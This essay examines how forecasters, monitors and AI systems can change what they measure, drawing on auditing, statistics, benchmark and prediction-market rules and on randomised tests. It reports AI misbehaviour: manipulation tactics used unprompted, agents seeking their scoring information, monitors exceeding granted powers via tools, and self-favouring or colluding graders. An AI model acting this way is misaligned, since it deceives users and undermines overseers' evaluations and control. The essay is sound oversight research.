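In 1996, Noggle described manipulation as trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. A scammer who texts a parent while posing as their child fits this description well. Klenk's counterexample is Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." She may believe nothing false, and her alarm may be appropriate. Noggle later redefined manipulation as an attempt to induce a mistake, mainly to deal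 with cases of pressure like this one. Marcia Baron instead treats trickery and pressure as two separate kinds of manipulation, which covers the example but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

Klenk instead proposes that manipulators are indifferent to their targets' reasons. They choose a method because it works, not to reveal reasons to the other person. On this account, someone can manipulate people without wanting to trick them. Klenk applies it to a website owner who uses software that tests several designs and automatically installs whichever sells most, even if that design happens to mislead customers. The account can also apply to software itself, based on the software's function. A button that starts the next video is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to give them a reason to.

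The account may count too much as manipulation. People who dress up for a job interview choose their clothes for the effect, yet Klenk agrees that this doesn't look like manipulation. A defender could answer that smart clothes do give the employer a reason, by showing that the applicant takes the job seriously, but it's hard to know how many other cases could be excused in the same way. Klenk also concedes that the account might imply that every generative AI system is manipulative. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. For the fund's forecaster, that means comparing 100% with 50%.

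### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes instead of settling on one of these accounts. They also examine how well each axis can be measured.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. The system may never learn to act on that incentive, and a language model can manipulate without one by imitating manipulative passages in the text it learned from. Carroll and colleagues still expect a large share of learned manipulation to come from training incentives, which is a good reason to remove those incentives whatever definition a rule uses.

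*Intent*, in their sense, means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about its moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. Without intent, a definition would classify a system as manipulative even if it took a harmful, covert action only once, by chance, while trying random actions to learn. But intent has to be detected, and the system may use different concepts from people, so its planning may not look like a plan to change anyone's mind even when that is the result.

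*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people what they were aware of, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to report an influence they hadn't noticed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots, still makes covertness central. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them, and measures its effect by changes in their beliefs.

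*Harm* has to be judged against how the person would have fared otherwise. For a recommender, the comparison might be with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no feed at all. Not every change can count as harm, because people change anyway and a news service is supposed to update their beliefs. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses mathematics exercises to improve what pupils know would then count as manipulative. A ban on manipulation in this sense would also cover an algebra evaluator that tutors, although the tutoring harms nobody. The separate objection to the tutoring is that it compromises the evaluator's measurement of how well pupils would have done without its help.

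### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured manipulative behaviour separately from its apparent effects. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as a *process harm* even when it fails. An *outcome harm* requires a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests.

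The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, personal investment and health supplements. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while it pursued a goal they didn't know about, such as winning support for a policy. In half of these chats, the model's instructions also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Everyone then gave a final view and had chances to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

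To measure the process, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a goal but no such instruction. The second figure matters for reporters because it shows that a system with a goal can use these tactics without being told to.

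The effects didn't follow the same pattern:

| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of chat changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them |
| Investment | Both kinds beat the cards. Instructions to manipulate strengthened existing views more often, but didn't significantly increase reversals of opinion or the number of people who staked money |
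| Health | Without instructions to manipulate, the chat strengthened existing views less often than the cards did. With them, it reversed more opinions than either |

Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

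Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure *persuasive* efficacy because it can't distinguish someone who yielded to pressure from someone who heard a good argument. The cards were also one-sided, so the results compare two kinds of influence and don't show how far either moved people from the views they would otherwise have held. The supplements, investment funds and campaign groups were fictitious, and nobody suffered real harm.

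If a pollster used such a chatbot to measure support for a policy, Y would be public opinion, and either version of the chatbot could change it during the interview. Removing the instructions to manipulate would make the interviews more respectful, but these results give little reason to expect the poll to be much more accurate. A shift in opinion also would not prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

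### Where manipulation and lost independence come apart

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way to get a person to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Someone who heats a thermometer to win an automatically settled bet doesn't need to get anyone to do anything. If the plan instead depends on an official believing the reading, the trickery account might apply. A monitor that crashes a server to make its forecast come true doesn't do so by influencing anyone's mind either. A ban on manipulation therefore doesn't cover most influence through the action and instrument routes.

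It also misses some of the influence a monitor has through its reports. When the monitor openly reports a 30% risk if the engineers go home and a 5% risk if they move the traffic, it gives them accurate reasons to act but still changes Y.

Manipulation can also leave the measured quantity unchanged. Suppose a newspaper's bank forecaster adds, "Your neighbours are already in the queue", to frighten readers into buying subscriptions. Some subscribe, but nobody moves their savings, so the forecaster has wronged its readers without changing the chance of a run. Manipulation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of independence.

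A definition of manipulation does help to allow a useful alarm while forbidding a "failure certain" message that provokes a shutdown, which a ban on all effects couldn't do. The message comes true only because the engineers conclude that the server will fail whatever they do, when moving the traffic would have cut the risk to 5%. The monitor wrongs them by leading them to that false conclusion. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of manipulation by true statements, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes.

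The four accounts agree less about the newspaper whose forecast would come true whether it was 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose the forecaster picks 90% because the newspaper's owner has bet against the bank.

| Account | "Failure certain", sent to provoke a shutdown | 90%, picked to help the owner's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | No, the engineers reason from what they read | No, the depositors do too |
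| Hidden influence | Yes, if the engineers can't see why the monitor sent it | Yes, if depositors can't find out that 10% would also have come true |
| Trickery | Yes, it makes them misjudge their options | Doubtful, because 90% is correct once published |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes |

The last row looks the most useful for a rule, but it depends on motive. A monitor that earns a point for every avoided outage might send the engineers the truthful 30% and 5% only because doing so prevents outages. On a strict reading of Klenk's account, that makes an excellent warning manipulative. His comparison with what the system would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons gives a better answer here, because a monitor that aimed only to inform the engineers would have sent the same two figures. The comparison gives no single answer in the newspaper case, because a forecaster that aimed only to inform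 depositors, and had to print one correct number, could have printed any of the three.

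## How institutions keep measurers independent

Rules that depend on motive are hard to enforce, and most institutions that rely on measurement avoid them. The rules for auditors, statisticians, pollsters and publishers of interest-rate benchmarks restrict what the measurer may own, what powers it may hold, when it may publish and which data it may use, but they seldom define influence. For example, a member of an audit team who owns ten shares in the client breaks the American rule, even if nobody could show that the shares changed the accounts.

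These rules guard against failures in two directions. The measurer may move the quantity, as when a bank forecast starts a run. Or the party being measured may move the measurer, as when a company threatens to replace an auditor who won't approve its accounts. The report, action and instrument routes all start from the measurer, so they don't cover the threat. To write it down, let M be what the measured party does to the reporter. The reporter isn't independent if

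P(F | do(Y = y), do(M = m))

changes with m, meaning that the report shifts while the facts stay the same. Taken literally, this test also catches an honest company that hands over its invoices, because invoices change an auditor's report too. Real rules therefore pick out particular kinds of M, mainly payments, threats and false documents.

### Auditors who may not check their own work

Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation S-X, an auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would have to agree that it is. This standard is too vague to apply by itself, so the SEC first considers whether a service or relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, or leaves the auditor checking its own work, acting as the client's management, or arguing the client's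 case.

Let Y be a company's true profit, R its accounts and F the auditor's opinion. An auditor who keeps the company's books writes R and then certifies it, which opens the instrument route. An auditor who helps to run the company can change Y, which opens the action route. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and management functions.

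The SEC's version of the list makes an exception for bookkeeping if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be subject to audit procedures. The test is whether the auditor's work could affect the figures it will later audit, regardless of how honestly it kept the books. An inspector can therefore apply the rule without estimating the size of any effect.

Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act deal with pressure from the client. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying auditors, and required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. One section forbids executives to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" an auditor, but only if they act for the purpose of making the accounts misleading, so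 a prosecutor again has to prove a motive.

Clients still pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested how much this matters, using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

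The factories in that group also cut their pollution. Independent measurement had more influence on pollution, through its reports, than captured measurement did, and the regulator welcomed this. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the lottery, the central fund or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect.

### Deciding when a figure comes out

Official statistics often influence the quantities they measure. A high inflation figure can move interest rates within seconds and so affect later inflation. The codes for statistics offices aren't meant to prevent this.

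The United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, require agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. They also require agencies to keep individual data confidential and use them only for statistics. This protects the accuracy of the data as well as people's privacy, because anyone who thought their answers might reach the tax office would have a reason to understate their income.

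The 2017 edition of the *European Statistics Code of Practice* gives the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. The office must announce release times in advance and give everyone the figures at the same time. If it lets any outsider see them early, it must justify, control and publicise the arrangement. These rules keep a minister from holding back a bad figure until after an election and traders from getting it ten minutes before everyone else.

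The European code also forbids dismissing the head of a statistics office for reasons that compromise professional independence. No such code protected the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, when President Trump dismissed her hours after the bureau published weak job figures, alleging without evidence that someone had rigged them. The dismissal couldn't change the figures already published, but any successor would know that she was dismissed after publishing weak ones.

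Exit polls get stricter treatment. Section 66A of Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it a crime to publish, before voting ends, a forecast based on what people said after voting. Evidence that such forecasts affect voting comes from French overseas territories that used to vote after the mainland's result was public. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Müller and colleagues (2015) compared elections before and after a reform ended this. They estimated that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who voted more likely to back the expected winner.

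Once the polls have closed, P(Y | do(F)) is the same for every forecast F, so the embargo completely prevents the published forecast from affecting the result. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the embargo doesn't require destroying any answers. It works because nobody needs an exit poll to vote. A depositor, however, couldn't use a bank forecast sealed until the end of the week, and a server alarm sealed for an hour would reach the engineers after the outage.

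### Benchmarks after LIBOR

LIBOR was a set of interest rates that banks and borrowers around the world wrote into their contracts. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. In 2012, British and American regulators fined Barclays for submitting false rates. Its traders had asked for figures that would benefit their trades, and during the financial crisis the bank had submitted low figures to look healthier.

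Dropping the highest and lowest submissions limited how far one bank could move the average, but one bank could still move it. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.05% submits 3.20% instead, the calculation drops that figure, but the bank at 3.13% moves into the middle group and the average rises to 3.095%. If the dishonest bank is due to receive this rate on $10 billion for three months, it gains $250,000, even though the real cost of borrowing, Y, hasn't changed.

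The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, responded in 2013 with its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*, which call for benchmarks based on observable transactions between independent parties. The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 requires input data that accurately represent the market a benchmark is meant to measure, and gives priority to transaction data where they are available and appropriate. In effect, the publisher must justify using R as a stand-in for Y.

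The regulation also requires a publisher to separate its benchmark work from any business that could create a conflict of interest, and forbids it to pay its staff in ways that create one. Those staff may not contribute to the benchmark by making bids, offers or trades, unless the published method requires it.

Basing a benchmark on real trades makes it harder to lie about the rate, but anyone who can trade can still move the rate itself. The leading benchmark for exchange rates already used trades, from a one-minute window around 4 p.m. in London, and dealers at several large banks coordinated their trading in that window to push the rate. Regulators fined the banks more than $4 billion in November 2014. The publisher widened the window to five minutes the next year, which made the rate more expensive to push. Using real trades had not prevented this kind of manipulation, and only limiting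 who may trade, or raising the cost of trading, could help prevent it.

### Bets that one person can settle

A US prediction market sells *event contracts*, which typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price works as a forecast. Everyone who contributes to the forecast has a stake in the outcome. The law therefore can't require them to be disinterested, as it can with auditors, and instead restricts which contracts can be offered. Exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and they mostly judge this themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that an exchange can certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without prior review.

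The phrase leaves open how much influence is too much. CFTC staff partly answered this in a March 2026 advisory to exchanges. According to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the staff warned that contracts may carry a higher risk of manipulation if they settle based on the actions of one person or a small group, such as a referee.

The CFTC developed this in a rule it proposed in June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The proposal concerns a separate power to ban contracts as contrary to the public interest if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, which includes sport. The CFTC looks favourably on contracts about final scores and season-long statistics, because a single participant usually lacks the "determinative capacity" to settle them and an attempt to do so would leave odd patterns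 in the play. It looks unfavourably on contracts about one pitch, one shot or one foul, which a single player or coach can settle.

The CFTC doesn't put a number on determinative capacity, but the do() notation gives a natural one. For a person whose possible actions are a, it is

C = max P(Y | do(A = a)) − min P(Y | do(A = a)).

Suppose a baseball pitcher misses the strike zone 20% of the time when aiming at the middle of it and 98% of the time when aiming wide. For a bet on whether the next pitch misses, C is 78 percentage points. If the same pitcher can lower the team's chance of winning from 50% to 30% by playing badly, C for a bet on the game is only 20 points. These numbers are invented, but a pitcher can surely change the odds of a single pitch more than the odds of a game.

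Tennis fits less well because one player can lose a match at will and so settle a bet on it with near certainty. The CFTC relies on detection here, reasoning that a tennis player or golfer who tried to skew play would typically stand out against the game and their own record. That is weaker protection than having the outcome depend on many people, and a player who loses narrowly to a strong opponent may not stand out at all.

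Several of the disfavoured contracts would reward harm. A bet on a named athlete's injury gives someone a reason to cause it, and a bet on fouls could encourage players to commit them. Principal-aligned payments would address these cases by changing who profits from the harm, whereas the CFTC would usually remove the contract. Another concern in the proposal is that traders could use prices to mislead people. Those planning an attack could buy contracts that pay if no attack happens, which would lower the apparent risk and draw guards away from the target. They would be using the report route to protect their plan, and might be willing to lose the bet.

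Sometimes redrafting the contract is enough. The law firm Katten (2026) describes how the proposal handles a bet on whether a foreign leader will leave office by a certain date. Because assassination is one way to satisfy that condition, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving assassination unless it limited the qualifying exits to routes such as electoral defeat, resignation and natural death. This restriction is close to a path-specific objective, since the bettor can still profit from the leader's departure but not from an assassination. It would fail if a rival poisoned the leader and passed it off as a heart attack, just as a path-specific objective would fail if a monitor could disguise a crash as an ordinary fault.

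Under the proposal, settling on public, objective data counts in a contract's favour. Such data leave less room for judgment and help exchanges spot suspicious trading. They don't guarantee a true reading, since the Paris sensor's record was also public and objective. A bet on a day's temperature doesn't involve sport or any other listed activity, so the public-interest factors wouldn't apply to it, and only the general duty to avoid easily manipulated contracts would.

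On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule that amends its regulation and adds an appendix on event contracts, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), the rule keeps the proposal's central test that a contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles. It also keeps case-by-case review. The text of the 2011 rule banned all contracts in the listed categories, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in practice the CFTC had examined the public interest case by case.

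Case-by-case review is slow compared with the market. Katten reports that exchanges listed about 1,600 event contracts a day in April 2025 and 162,000 a day a year later. Under the proposal, the CFTC would have ten days after listing to open a review and 90 more to finish it, and the exchange could refuse to suspend trading in the meantime. A contract on that night's game would pay out long before the review ended. In practice, the exchange itself has to avoid listing contracts that can be manipulated, although it earns money from listing them.

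### Limits for an AI reporter

Each kind of restriction has a counterpart for an AI system, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Restriction | Human version | Version for an AI reporter | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | Auditors may not own a client's shares | No reward, budget or assets that depend on Y | A score for accuracy |
| No actuators | Benchmark staff may not trade | Read-only access to whatever it measures | The report itself |
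| Sealed reports | Exit polls wait until voting ends | Nobody reads the answer until Y is settled | Warnings, which arrive too late |
| A second instrument | Inspectors repeat a factory's pollution test | A separate log that the reporter can't write to | Changes to Y itself |

The rule against having a stake in the result needs the most care when applied to AI systems. The SEC bars auditors from charging a client a contingent fee, one that depends on a particular result. A Brier score is similar because it depends on the outcome, so a forecaster with no financial holdings can still improve its score by provoking a bank run it predicted. The closest equivalent of an auditor's flat fee is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's outputs don't influence how it is trained.

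A second instrument helps only if whatever corrupts one reading doesn't corrupt the other. Suppose a monitor could falsify each of two outage logs unnoticed in one hour out of ten. If the opportunities are independent, it can falsify both in one hour out of a hundred. If both logs run on the server it monitors, it may be able to falsify both in one hour out of ten. For much the same reason, the Gujarat researchers sent a different team to repeat the measurements.

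An AI evaluator needs protection from the system it is testing, because that system can tailor its answers to the marking scheme. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had looked for information about how their evaluation was scored. Sarbanes-Oxley bans misleading auditors, but a legal penalty wouldn't deter an AI system, so the equivalent protection would be to keep the marking scheme where the system can't read it.

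### Standards for people who evaluate AI

Recent standards for AI evaluation mostly borrow from auditing. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits developers who sign it to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks. It exempts models sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) is weaker because it requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved but doesn't require them to involve any.

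The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers. Under that general standard, a body that has advised a company on its management system should wait at least two years before certifying it, so that it doesn't check its own work.

Evaluators have also written standards for themselves. In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited duration at the lowest to continuous checks at the highest, designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

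These requirements all concern relations between organisations. An evaluation firm could meet them all, owning no shares in the developer and doing no consulting for it, and still use the developer's own model to grade the answers.

### Copies, and powers that nobody granted

Rules for auditors assume that the auditor and the client employ different people, but the same AI model can both do the work and grade it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to rate their own text above text that human judges considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text showed a stronger preference for it. The models they tested are old now, but a grader can evidently be biased even with no financial interest in the result.

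Shared blind spots may do more damage than favouritism. Suppose a model writes programs and one in ten has a hidden fault. If a reviewer with a different background misses a fifth of these faults, 2% of all programs pass review with a fault. A copy of the model may well miss four fifths, because whatever led the model to make the mistake also stops the copy from seeing it. In that case, 8% of all programs pass with a fault. Neither copy has influenced the other, so a search for payments, threats or messages between them would find nothing.

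Rotating between copies of a model fails for the same reason. Replacing an audit partner after five years brings in somebody with a different career and no friends at the client, whereas a new copy has the same weights as the last one. Two copies could also favour each other through the acausal reasoning described earlier. A developer can use another company's model as the grader, though models trained on much the same text may still share many blind spots.

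The other difficulty is that an AI monitor's powers are harder to list than an auditor's. An accountant who has no authority to sign contracts for a client doesn't gain it by learning more about the client's business. An AI monitor's powers depend on its tools and on what those tools can reach. Suppose a firm gives its server monitor read-only access to the logs, plus a program for running short scripts to analyse them. If the scripts can also send requests over the network, the monitor can overload the server, although nobody gave it permission to touch the server. A list of its permissions wouldn't reveal this. An inspector would have to follow every chain of tools from the monitor to Y, and do so again whenever the firm added a tool.

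Some of those chains pass through other AI systems. Suppose the firm replaces its engineers with a repair agent that restarts the server whenever the monitor reports a risk above 20%. The monitor still only writes reports, but a report of 21% now restarts the server, just as a command would. A ban on actuators would have to either allow such reports, which lets the monitor restart the server at will, or forbid them, which prevents it from raising the alarm.

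## Testing whether a reporter has moved its quantity

Even if a firm tightly limits its monitor's powers, someone still has to check whether the monitor has changed how often servers fail. Comparing its reports with later outcomes can't show whether it has. A report may match the outcome because the monitor detected a failure that was already coming or because the report helped cause it, and a warning that prevents a failure looks like a false alarm.

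### Why a good record proves so little

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit less.

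Suppose 60% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while radiotherapy raises survival with fast tumours from 25% to 40%. When everyone was treated, the two groups were 20 points apart. Now that patients with fast tumours go untreated, the gap is 35 points, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, even though it has harmed patients. At a hospital that had previously treated nobody, the same improvement would mean that the model had helped.

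Helpful reports can look inaccurate for the same reason. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without. Among patients with high-risk traces, the death rate was about 30% lower with alerts. If the system's forecasts had been exactly right for high-risk patients without alerts, about three in ten of the deaths it predicted for high-risk patients with alerts would not have happened.

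Outcomes like these also make poor training data. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a new score fitted to the results would underestimate the danger. Similarly, a server monitor retrained on hours when the engineers obeyed its alarm would estimate the risk in those hours at 5%. It would stop raising the alarm, the engineers would go home, and 30% of the servers would fail.

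Sometimes a report changes how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. For example, if doctors withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die, the patient dies, but might have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction *operative* if it changes only how the outcome comes about, and *transformative* if it changes the outcome itself. The hospital's records look the same whether or not the patient would have died anyway.

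Records from before a model was used offer a partial check. A model is *calibrated* if outcomes occur as often as it predicts, for example in 30% of the cases it rates at 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with one treatment and two groups of patients, that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing. They treat this as bad news, since a medical model is supposed to change something, but someone testing for influence could find it reassuring. However, any other change over the same period, such as a new drug, could cancel out a real effect.

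### Hiding a random share of the reports

An experiment avoids this problem. The reporter writes a report for every case, and a random draw then decides which reports reach their readers. The tester compares how often the outcome occurs when the report is delivered and when it is withheld. Counterfactual oracles use the same draw for training, but a test also needs the outcomes of cases where people read the report.

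Take the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p and a forecaster that always reports 10%. The chance of a run is 10% when the newspaper hides the forecast and 18% when it prints it. How many cases does it take to detect the difference? The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting an effect of the expected size. With rates p₀ and p₁ and their average p̄, each group needs

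n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For 0.10 and 0.18 this comes to 295. The table adds some other cases, all invented.

| What the tester wants to detect | Hidden reports | Shown reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bank runs rising from 10% to 18%, half the forecasts hidden | 295 | 295 |
| The same rise, one forecast in 20 hidden | 166 | 3,154 |
| Server failures falling from 30% to 5% after an alarm | 36 | 36 |
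| Bank runs rising from 0.10% to 0.18% | about 34,300 | about 34,300 |

Collecting 590 weekly forecasts at a single bank would take more than eleven years. Hiding only one forecast in twenty would leave fewer readers without a forecast, but the test would need over five times as many cases in total.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. For the experiment, court staff calculated a risk score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending case numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

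In the first 1,891 cases, the score made little difference overall. People later failed to appear in court in 29.3% of the cases where the judge had no score and 29.7% of those where the judge had one. That is weaker than a finding of no effect. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.6 points to a rise of about 4.6. (The researchers have since analysed a second trial, in Utah, in *Triage Score* (2026).)

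### Generated, shown and acted on

The same Wisconsin data show why it helps to test each step of the report route separately. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses four variables: the system's recommendation, whether the judge sees it, the judge's decision, and the outcome. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it. The 5.6-point increase has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be chance.

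Yet the share of people who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. Showing the judge the system's recommendation raised the use of cash bail from 43% to 52% when the system recommended bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% when the system recommended release. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at the overall bail rate would have concluded that the judge ignored the score.

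To attribute any change in the outcome to the judge's decision, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the people arrested don't know whether the judge saw a score. If a judge told someone "the computer thinks you're dangerous", the remark itself might affect whether that person came back to court.

A firm can test for such side paths by randomising the response as well as the report. Suppose 30% of servers fail when the alarm is hidden from engineers, 33% when engineers see it but aren't allowed to act on it, and 5% when they are allowed to move the traffic. The increase from 30% to 33% comes from some path other than moving the traffic, perhaps customers rushing to download their files. The firm can't replace this test by looking only at cases where engineers chose to do nothing, because they may have had good reasons to leave those servers alone.

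Comparing hidden reports with shown ones also doesn't detect any damage caused by producing the reports, such as the load from the monitor's test requests. To detect that damage, the firm would have to switch the monitor off during some randomly chosen hours.

### Assigning predictions by coin toss

A tester can assign predictions at random instead of hiding them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose this for yes-or-no predictions, before anyone trains or deploys a model. The tester gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a standard statistical test, which directly tests whether reporting a prediction affects the outcome.

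The method assumes that predictions affect all kinds of cases in much the same way, that outcomes arrive promptly and that people record them correctly. If a prediction frightens some people and reassures others, the effects may cancel out in the averages. The test can therefore miss influence, though a positive result would still reveal it.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Gower-Winter and Krempl took six public datasets, on subjects such as breast cancer and loan approvals, and added invented effects of predictions on outcomes. Ten cases per group were enough to detect the very largest effects in their simplest model, while 10,000 were too few to detect the smallest. They use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for the effects that can't be detected with a given number of cases.

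Their formula for the minimum number of cases gives about 145 per group for rates of 0.10 and 0.18, half the figure in the table. At that sample size the average result only just reaches significance, so about half of experiments with that many cases would miss the effect.

For real data, they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended clothes at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated left and right as the two predictions and clicks as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This tests the statistics on real behaviour, but it doesn't show how people respond to predictions they read and believe.

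A newspaper could hardly use the method, because it would have to announce at random that sound banks were about to fail. That would be much worse than leaving out a forecast.

### How strong the effect is in live systems

Outsiders can sometimes measure a deployed system's influence without its owner's help. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged web search results before users saw them. A search ranking is a kind of report because it shows users which pages the engine rates as most relevant. Over five months, the extension collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half.

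The experiment estimates what the researchers call *performative power*,

PP = max over a of the average over q of E|z(a₀, q) − z(a, q)|,

where a₀ is the usual arrangement, a is an alternative, and z is 1 if the user who makes search q clicks on the result and 0 otherwise. The measured change in the click rate is only a lower bound. Some untried arrangement might move more clicks, and clicks gained on some searches can hide clicks lost on others, as with the bail decisions.

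Other systems can amplify a small change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform in which a campaign altered at most one in 400 of the videos that users saw. Total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15% during the campaign week, and some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. The researchers concluded that the recommender had adapted to the campaign. A test that ends before other systems adapt will therefore measure a different effect from a longer one.

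### Where the experiment breaks down

Rare events need enormous samples, as the last row of the sample-size table shows, and a one-off event can't be in both groups. Even a perfect trial on thousands of small banks would establish only an average effect, not what a forecast did to one large bank in a particular week.

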